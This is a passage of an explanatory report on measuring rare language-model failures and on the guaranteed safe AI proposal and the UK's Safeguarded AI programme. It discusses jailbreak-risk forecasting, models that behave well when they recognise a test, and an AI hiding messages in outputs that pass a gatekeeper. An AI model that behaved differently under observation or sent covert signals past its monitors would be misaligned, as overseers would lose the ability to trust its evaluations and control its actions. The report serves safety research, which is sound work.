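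For GPT-2 Small, 50-token continuations and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. It used about 950 times less computation, including retraining. For more common events, retraining takes more computation than it saves. The method used more than twice as much computation as plain sampling to estimate the probability that "the", "was" and "people" appear in that order, which is about 10⁻⁴.

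These events are very different from a real failure, such as an agent deleting important data. For real failures, Yang and colleagues suggest training the copy towards a necessary step, like issuing a delete command, and then checking which runs really were failures. If the training neglects some route to the failure, the estimate will usually be too low, as in the example with two harmful answers, and auditors cannot detect the gap from the weights of the observed samples. They also could not check the estimate against the true rate, because nobody has reliable true rates for real failures this rare.

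Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from chemical physics that doesn't change the model. It cuts an existing answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours the rare behaviour. A later calculation corrects for this bias. They looked for unusually hard-to-read stories from TinyStories-8M, a model trained on simple children's stories. For the same number of generated tokens, they obtained estimates for stories far rarer than any in 4.2 million plain samples. Many of these rarer stories were strings of repeated syllables.

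The two kinds of analysis used about a billion tokens, which Dorman and colleagues compare with the roughly 10¹⁵ tokens a month that Google reported processing. By that measure, a large developer could run the same analysis on its own model. However, Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events and found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

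Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into more likely steps. If a failure has probability 10⁻⁵, an auditor may be able to define five stages leading to it, each passed by one in ten of the runs that reach it. At each stage, the auditor drops the runs that fail to pass and makes varied copies of the rest. Multiplying the five pass rates gives the estimate. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that 20,000 samples per stage, or 100,000 in all, can replace the 10 million plain samples needed for a 10% error.

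Progress is hard to measure because half an answer often gives little sign of whether the rest will be harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore group unfinished answers by the model's internal values early on and by a harmfulness score later. Their method, the weighted ensemble, assigns each unfinished answer a share of the total probability. At each checkpoint, it gives every group about the same number of copies and divides the group's probability among them, so unusual beginnings get more samples. The estimate is right on average however the groups are chosen, but a poor choice makes it noisy.

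Researchers estimated how often TinyStories-33M continues one prompt with a toxic story. The best version of their sampling method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. A version that used only the toxicity score needed more than twice as many as plain sampling.

The better versions reportedly came within 1% to 4% of the true rate, but this is less impressive than it looks because the reference rate, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, was itself uncertain by nearly 30%. It was based on about 13 toxic stories in about a million plain samples. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the rarest harmful answer had a reference rate of 0.25%, based on about 25 examples. The weighted ensemble gave an estimate of 0.31%, while Liu and colleagues' run of the refusal-steering method gave 0.57%.

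Liu and colleagues' method also lets auditors reuse the same samples if they later widen their definition of harmful text, because all the text comes from the original model. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, their estimates for the enlarged event stayed within about 15% of the reference, while estimates from two methods that had targeted the original event were about 60% too low.

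All these methods hold the prompt fixed and vary the answer. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead drew random inputs and estimated how often a given token became the model's top choice. They studied transformers with one, two and four layers and events with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. The reference rates came from 2³² samples (about 4 billion), so the rarest events occurred only about four times.

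Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples and returned zero. A rival method that recombines pieces of the network's internal values tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method, which applies splitting to those internal values, came closest on average, but its estimates varied more. An auditor's choice should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model may reasonably choose the method that tends to overestimate.

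### Forecasting from a small test

A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each prompt in a small test and use it to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they find that roughly

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

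with constants C and k that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same factor. If the level is 10⁻⁸ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for one in 1,000, the factor is 0.75. The forecast for one in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴·⁵, and for one in 100,000 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

Jones and colleagues tried this by prompting versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

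The researchers saved some of the computation because in most tests they used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the model computes in a single pass. To cover any wording of the harmful answer, they had to sample 100 or even 500 answers to each prompt. Their forecasts also never went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the number of prompts tested. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses a day would mean extrapolating six orders of magnitude from a line fitted to ten points.

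| Method | Model | Event | Rarest case tested | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering away from refusal | Models that refuse harmful requests | Harmful answer | About 10⁻⁴ | 10–20 times fewer samples |
| Iterative unalignment | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | A given token appears | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Over 800 times less computation on average below 10⁻⁷ |
| Rewriting endings | TinyStories-8M | Hard-to-read story | Rarer than 4.2 million samples could show | No single figure |
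| Weighted ensemble | TinyStories-33M | Toxic story | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About 2 times fewer samples |
| Splitting on internal values | Transformers with 1–4 layers | A given token is the top choice | About 10⁻⁹ | No single figure |
| Extreme-value forecast | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Worst prompt of 90,000 | 1 prompt in 90,000 | 100 times fewer prompts |

The savings are largest for the events furthest from real harm, and they also depend on the auditor's access. Retraining a copy requires the model's weights, and steering requires control of its internal values. Forecasting requires either output probabilities or a great many repeated answers to each prompt. Rewriting endings and forecasting from repeated answers can work from the model's text alone, so they better suit an outside auditor with ordinary customer access.

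### Mechanistic estimation

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is trying to calculate a network's expected output from its weights, without running the network on any input or proving a bound. Its researchers call this mechanistic estimation.

For example, if the input z to a single ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Computing this from the formula takes one step, while sampling would need about 21,000 draws to reach an error of 1%.

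In a deeper network, the values after the first layer no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and they depend on one another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes these values with cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the averages and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method carries cumulants up to a chosen order through the network, layer by layer, and ignores nearly all the rest.

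Bound propagation and the compact proofs described earlier have to assume that every small error does harm. Mechanistic estimation assumes instead that what it leaves out mostly cancels. This makes its estimates much tighter, but it also means they guarantee nothing about a particular network.

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that for wide networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, the method can reach a given average error with about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of units per layer. The proof requires a fairly small target error and polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks. With 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic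 operations, but minor steps take up most of the running time in the current code.

The mechanistic method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output of a four-layer network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate still had an error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 × 10⁻⁶.

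All of these networks were untrained. Training gives the weights structure, and the assumption that leftover terms cancel may then fail where the network has learned something. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will have to treat the learned part separately, probably using the training history, which outside auditors can rarely access. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, such as a bell curve, and there is no such formula for the prompts that people type.

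### Hostile users

Every estimate so far applies to a fixed way of sampling prompts and answers. Hostile users choose their own prompts, and auditors can correct for this only to the extent that they know how those users behave.

The simplest correction is for their number. Suppose a share η of requests is hostile and produces a failure with probability h, while ordinary requests do so with probability o. The overall failure rate is

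(1 − η)o + ηh.

Suppose a system fails on one in 10 million ordinary requests and one in 100 hostile requests, and one request in 1,000 is hostile. The overall failure rate is then about one in 100,000, and hostile requests cause 99% of the failures. A test on ordinary requests alone would understate the rate about a hundredfold.

Wang and colleagues use this method to estimate jailbreak rates for a given share of hostile users from the internal values of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether conversations are safe. For shares of at least one in 1,000, their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, though the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% either way. The method worked on a second style of attack only after the team recalibrated it on labelled data, which doesn't exist for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

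Auditors can also account for users who repeat a prompt. If each try succeeds with probability p, a user who makes k tries gets at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is one in a million, a user needs about 700,000 tries for an even chance of success, which would cost $7,000 at a cent each. That is cheap for a determined attacker if success is worth a lot.

This kind of correction cannot account for an attacker who searches for better prompts. The value of h depends on the attacker's skill and effort, and it can jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when somebody finds a prompt that works. More random trials do not help here. The useful evidence is how long capable people took to break the system, rather than a failure rate.

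### Use that differs from the test

Ordinary users can also use a system differently from how it was tested, without meaning any harm. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how much this can matter when a language model writes a game's rules as a program and a planner uses that program to choose its moves. The acceptance check compares the program with the real game on randomly played games.

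One program left out a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of competently played ones. The program could still score 100% on the check, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner considered. But a planner using an equivalent program scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them. If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, a check of N random games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, which for this rule is 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100.

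A larger sample would have caught that omission, but enlarging the sample is not always enough. In a game Aguilar Martín designed to show this, a faulty program passed all 8,156 comparisons and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the check with a competently played one exposed the fault.

If an auditor knows how the mix of uses will change, they can correct for it easily by estimating the failure rate for each kind of use and weighting the rates by the new shares. A cruder correction requires only a limit on how much the mix changes. If no input is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most M times the rate in the test, so n trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3M/n. With M = 20, ruling out one failure in a million takes 60 million trials without a failure, or $600,000 at one cent each. If some uses never occur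 in the test, M is infinite and this method gives no useful limit. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which helps until people find new uses for the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that somebody is testing it. Suppose it recognises a share r of trials and never fails in those, but otherwise fails at its normal rate. Only the remaining trials carry information, so the limit from n clean trials rises from 3/n to

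3/((1 − r)n).

If r is 90%, 3 million clean trials count as only 300,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000.

This correction depends on knowing r, but developers can measure only signs of recognition, such as a comment in the model's output that a scenario looks artificial. A model might recognise a test without showing any such sign. The formula also assumes that recognition is unrelated to the chance of failing, but the trials that give a model the best opportunity to do serious harm may be the most obviously staged. If the model recognises all of those, r is effectively 1 for the most serious failures, and no number of clean trials can put an upper limit on their rate.

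Auditors can make tests more realistic, which lowers r by an unknown amount. They can also sample from real use after release, where there is no test to recognise, but any failures they count will already have reached users.

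## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Some researchers have concluded from limits like these that no amount of testing is enough for a dangerous AI system, and that its developer should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the best-known plan for producing one. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

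The guaranteed safe AI proposal usually involves a gatekeeper, a program much simpler than the frontier model it controls, which passes on the model's actions only if a verifier can show that they are acceptably safe. The proposal does not require a proof about the model's weights. A British public agency committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea, then changed the programme's direction before anyone had finished a gatekeeper.

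### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings and must cover every future effect that matters for the safety specification. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and ideally reflects a collective decision about how much risk society will tolerate. The *verifier* provides the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

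In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing unacceptable happens. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, for instance 0.999 to 1.

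The world model returns a set of distributions because a single one would require the modeller to assign a probability to everything, including what people will do. A set lets the modeller specify limits and leave the rest open, and the verifier must check every possibility within those limits.

Most of the proofs described so far do not use a world model. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, cover only the networks' advice. With a world model, the specification can refer to aircraft collisions directly.

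### A water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the water flowing into a small tank, whose level h must stay between 2 and 10 metres. Each minute the AI chooses an inflow a, which raises the level by 0 to 2 metres, and customers draw an amount w, which lowers it by 0 to 1 metre:

h′ = h + a − w

This equation and the limits on w make up the world model, which does not assign probabilities to different levels of demand. The specification requires h to be between 2 and 10 at the end of every minute.

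The gatekeeper allows an inflow only if h + a ≤ 10, in case nobody draws any water, and h + a − 1 ≥ 2, in case customers draw the maximum. If the AI proposes anything else, a backup controller takes over for that minute. It sets the inflow to 1 if the level is 9 or lower, and to 0 otherwise. From a level between 2 and 9, the backup leads to a level between 2 and 10. From a level above 9, it leads to one between 8 and 10. So a tank that starts within the limits stays within them forever, whatever the AI proposes, and the proof is the same length however large or poorly understood the AI is.

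The proof concerns the model of the tank, though, and a burst main could drain the real tank faster than 1 metre a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this kind of error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per minute, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. A guarantee of 99% for a year requires an ε of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from records alone takes about 300 years without a burst, or one year without a burst on 300 similar tanks. The proof removes the need to sample the AI's behaviour, but somebody still has to collect data on how often the pipes burst. An engineer could also make the tank match the model by fitting an outlet too narrow to carry more than the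 limit.

### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by the kind of guarantee they produce.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that auditors can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Chooses new test inputs according to how the system responded to earlier ones |
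| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to choose inputs |
| 6 | Estimates probabilities by a method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but searches first where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

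"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" states that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, but it defines guaranteed safe AI more broadly. Besides a proof, the definition accepts a limit on the probability of failure, an asymptotic guarantee "or other comparable assurance". The formal version also permits a verifier that never finishes and only keeps improving its estimate.

An asymptotic guarantee means the estimate approaches the right answer as the computation continues. But an auditor has to stop at some point, and the method may not yet have reached the sequence of events that causes the failure. Importance sampling has the same weakness.

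Reaching level 9 does not make a system safe. A verifier whose limits are very loose may show only that the probability of failure is at most 100%, which is still a sound limit. A limit from the rule of three does not reach level 9, however low it is, because a limit with 95% confidence can be wrong.

World models and specifications have their own scales. The world model scale starts with no model and rises through learned simulators that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Its top level also has no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A level 9 proof that relies on a learned simulator is no more trustworthy than the simulator.

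### Bounds in place of an exact model

Critics have objected to nearly every part of the plan. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, collected their objections and answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Much of the criticism came from Andrew Dickson, who argued that proofs can only concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would touch down safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson also argued that a useful model needs detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which people often cannot obtain.

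Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as its stated limits are correct. The proof holds even though the tank model does not predict demand, and the starting level need only be known to lie between 2 and 10. Modellers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen and probably a lot that cannot.

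This answer works well when physics or engineering supplies a limit, but less well when the only safe limits are too wide for the verifier to prove anything. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist who turned down co-authorship of the 2024 proposal, replied in a comment that it was "risible" to call useful overapproximations feasible. Ammann's own example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulator has no certified limit on its error.

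Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general argument that good world models are possible. The AI systems people fear most are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and such a system would itself need an accurate model of the world. But people may not be able to read the system's internal model, and it only has to be right often enough for the system's plans to succeed, while a model that supports a guarantee also has to cover the exceptions.

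DNA synthesis machines show how much the dispute depends on what the proof is meant to establish. The 2024 proposal describes an AI that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replied that predicting a virus's effect would mean simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Ammann thinks it would be enough to check only whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. That check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only viruses, although many bacteria cause disease without entering cells. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the proposal, had a simpler specification in mind, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof shows only that the machine cannot make anything else. This specification is exact, but it relies on the board's biological judgement, which the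 proof does not check.

### Has the problem only moved?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that using a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. He also pointed out that even a fairly small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification.

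Ammann and Omohundro largely agree with him about the weights, so they put a gatekeeper around the model. An AI may use any method to find a solution, but it must also supply a proof that the solution meets the specification. Checking such a proof is simple and takes little computation compared with finding it.

Moving the problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve. The tank's world model is one equation with two limits, while its controller may be enormous. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same comparison with chess, whose rules are far simpler than a program that plays it well. They also expect the effort per system to fall over time, because developers could check each new AI system against the same world model and specification, whereas thorough testing must be repeated for each one. A written model also gives regulators and the public something specific to dispute.

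The chess comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because chess already has a complete set of written rules. When a program in Aguilar Martín's experiment left out a single tiebreak rule, the planner that relied on it did markedly worse. An AI that searches for the best plan according to a world model will tend to find the places where the model is too optimistic, so the (1 − ε)ⁿ rule is safe only if ε accounts for this search. An average error rate measured in ordinary operation may be far too low a value for ε.

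Threat modelling has the same difficulties, because the person doing it also relies on beliefs about how the world works and usually leaves more of them unstated. The two methods also overlap, since Omohundro notes that a security proof needs a model of the attacker. The disagreement is mainly about whether a formal model is worth the effort. It seems to be worth it for a tank or a power grid, where engineers already have good equations. Hatfield-Dodds's argument is much stronger for an AI system that advises millions of people, because no one knows how to begin the formal model.

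### Backup controllers and short horizons

Dickson expected that any trustworthy guarantee would hold only for short periods. Ammann does not see this as a serious drawback if the system has a reliable backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next action or two, not that the AI will behave well indefinitely. The tank's gatekeeper checks only one minute ahead, which is enough to keep the level within its limits forever.

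The method requires a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so the backup must be able to stop the car. No backup can take back dangerous information once an AI has published it.

They also want a monitor that compares the real system with the world model's predictions and hands control to the backup when the two diverge. The guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, although Hatfield-Dodds, who called it an excellent idea, commented that a real guarantee would make it pointless. If the monitor detects a burst main only after the tank has drained below 2 metres, the proof will not have helped, so the safety case should also cover the monitor's reaction time.

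### Where a gatekeeper does not fit

A specification for the tank is easy to write. Specifying that an AI must never harm anyone is far harder, because harm has to be defined. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition that they call a starting point. It says an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Whether a doctor harms a patient by withholding an experimental drug then depends on whether the default includes the drug, and somebody has to decide that case by case.

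Ammann replies that many uses of AI do not need a general definition of harm, only a list of conditions the system must avoid, such as a tank level below 2 metres. She thinks this approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and some kinds of research, but not chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

This is a large concession, since conversation and writing are among the main uses of frontier models. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the urgent dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He added that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing power grids and computer networks would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do elsewhere.

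A very capable AI might also hide messages in outputs that pass the gatekeeper. If 200 valve settings are permissible each minute, the AI's choice among them can carry up to 7.6 bits, or around 11,000 bits a day. Ammann suggests proving that the permitted solution is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few useful tasks have a single correct answer, and one commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet the requirement. Ammann also suggests a weaker version, in which the verifier limits how much information the choice of solution can carry.

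Another problem is confirming that the machine in use is the one the proof describes, just as the running network has to match the one that was proved. Dickson doubted that an outsider could ever confirm this down to the transistors. Ammann proposed cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, but these have to be trustworthy themselves.

The hardest objection to answer concerns people who don't use a gatekeeper at all. Hatfield-Dodds argued that restricting AI to verified tools would be uncompetitive, and unstable because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. Omohundro agreed that small models running on phones may soon be dangerous, and concluded that society needs verified infrastructure that such models cannot subvert. This infrastructure would protect whatever lies behind it, but people could still run their own models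 without a gatekeeper.

### What the £59 million was for

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was already funding one through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA (2025) described the goal as "gatekeeper" AI that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to find and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents.

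The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and software engineers would create languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. Other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. By April 2025 nine teams were working on the third part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A team studying the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes, which gives some idea of how much work a world model can take.

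ARIA asked for full proposals for the £18 million in June 2025 and cancelled the award in November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

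In 2026 the agency also dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chat service. On the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This weakened the case for the second phase, because a safer alternative to open access is less useful once open access is normal.

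Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In May, Ammann (2026) wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis for the programme, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had "become less likely". The original plan had relied on successful demonstrations to build that agreement. The programme would instead aim to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

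| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | World models, specifications and proofs, mainly for controlling physical systems | Wider scope, including software and hardware, with the £18 million redirected here |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy, clinical trials, telecommunications and similar areas | Second physical phase cancelled; £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects |

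The new projects include software for containing AI agents and for protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept a further call open, with funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams must prove key security properties of software that is ready for real use, under stated assumptions about the attacker. ARIA also pays a separate team to attack the verified systems. This is sensible because an attacker can break a system that has a valid proof if one of the proof's assumptions is false.

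### Cheaper proofs and missing demand

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award partly because AI was making proofs easier to produce, not because proofs had become too difficult. It then widened the range of systems it hoped to verify, and its larger budget for tools reflects this optimism.

As Dickson predicted, AI has so far helped more with proving than with modelling and specification, where he thought most of the difficulty lay. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity money, Ammann (2026) wrote that AI agents were getting good at finding proofs, but that getting a real system's specification and assumptions right "remains genuinely hard". The move to software fits this pattern, because programmers can often define exactly what a component should do, and the world model consists mostly of the program's permitted inputs and the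 attacker's abilities. Dalrymple gave other reasons for the move, chiefly that software projects produce results sooner and that AI is making cyberattacks easier.

Even if proofs become cheaper, a developer who adopts a gatekeeper alone risks losing customers to competitors, because a gatekeeper restricts what a model can do. A law or an agreement among developers could remove that disadvantage, which is why the original programme needed consensus as well as technology. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that above some level of risk, developers should have to prove their systems safe. ARIA could pay researchers to develop the proofs, but it had no power to impose that requirement.

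ARIA changed course before it had a working gatekeeper, so governments and companies never had one to examine or reject. Ammann does not explain why agreement became less likely. A successful demonstration on a power grid might have changed some minds, or the attempt might have shown that the world model was too hard to build. ARIA put off finding out when it cancelled the second phase, although Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools improve.

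The remaining part of the plan is the one its critics disliked least. Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly a fan of using AI to write verified software, but that it was no substitute for work on AI safety. Dalrymple's favourite early project was a verified firewall for the connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. A proof about such a firewall would show which messages it lets through, but not that the AI sending them is safe or that the permitted messages are harmless.

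The programme also now relies more on the frontier models it was meant to guard against, because they will write many of the proofs. A small, trusted checker can reject a false proof but cannot detect a convenient gap in a specification that a model has proposed, so people have to review the specifications and world models themselves. One of Ammann's open questions is whether she can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

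## Software proofs written by AI

ARIA redirected money towards software partly because AI was making proofs cheaper. The usual excuse for weak evidence is that stronger evidence costs too much. Ordinary software offers a test of that excuse, because if cost was the obstacle, people should prove more as proofs get cheaper. People did prove more in 2026, but they mostly proved properties that were already easy to state, and the guarantees hold only for limited inputs and a simplified model of the machine.

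### What a proof used to cost

The standard example of a labor-intensive proof is the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. In 2009 its developers published a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires for every input. The proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a proof for a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

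Even after the seL4 engineers became experienced, they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, according to Langley (2026) in *We have proof automation now*. He also describes working for hours on a statement that turns out to be false. CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve a program's meaning, took less work, at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

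At these prices, even DARPA, which funds research for the US Department of Defense, had to choose what to verify. In 2012 it started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to protect vehicles such as drones from hackers. The programme's teams verified selected components, including seL4, and relied on those to isolate the rest. In one test on an unmanned helicopter, attackers who started with control of the unverified camera software could not reach the flight controls, even though the proofs covered only a small part of the helicopter's software.

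Automatic verifiers are the cheaper alternative because they need little or no human guidance. Researchers compare them every year in SV-COMP, the software counterpart of the neural network competition VNN-COMP. A tool usually gets 15 minutes of processor time to decide, for example, whether a program can ever reach a marked error or access memory it shouldn't. A correct answer of "proved" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 94% of the time, almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP. Tools also submit a witness, a file that other programs can use to recheck the answer.

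Loops are the main difficulty for these tools. To prove something about a loop that may run any number of times, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program. Without one, the verifier can check a fixed number of passes, such as the first ten, but can't prove anything about later ones. Supplying invariants was one of the main jobs of human experts, and language models have become good at it.

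### 239 proofs in a few weeks

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic published results from a project with Theorem, a program verification company. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google runs many such tests through its OSS-Fuzz service. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a specification, so nobody had to write one from scratch. While a fuzz test covers only the inputs tried, the proof shows that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for *every* input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.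 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and that the work took a few weeks.

A few weeks is the elapsed time, not the total effort, and it excludes the cost of computing. But even if all fifteen listed authors had done nothing else for a month, they would have spent 15 person-months on 239 proofs, compared with 240 person-months for seL4. This comparison makes the new proofs look more impressive than they are, because never crashing is a much weaker property than doing exactly what a specification requires, and even an image library that turned every picture into a black square could be proved never to crash.

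In some libraries, Claude first had to patch bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years. Those proofs apply only to the patched code, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee. Some proof attempts never succeeded, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets too.

The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers only what the test program calls. A function that no fuzz test reaches may still crash.
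- It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the same source.
- It stops at 64 megabytes. Suppose a library counts the bytes of a file with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. The library could be provably safe below 64 megabytes and still crash on a 5-gigabyte file.

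The proof covers every input below 64 megabytes, unlike a sample, but establishes nothing about larger ones. An auditor can therefore make the guarantee cover real use by adding a line of code that rejects larger files, which is much easier than extending the proof. The restriction to RISC-V processors is harder to deal with, since the user would have to run the program on one or commission another proof.

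### What people prove when proofs are cheap

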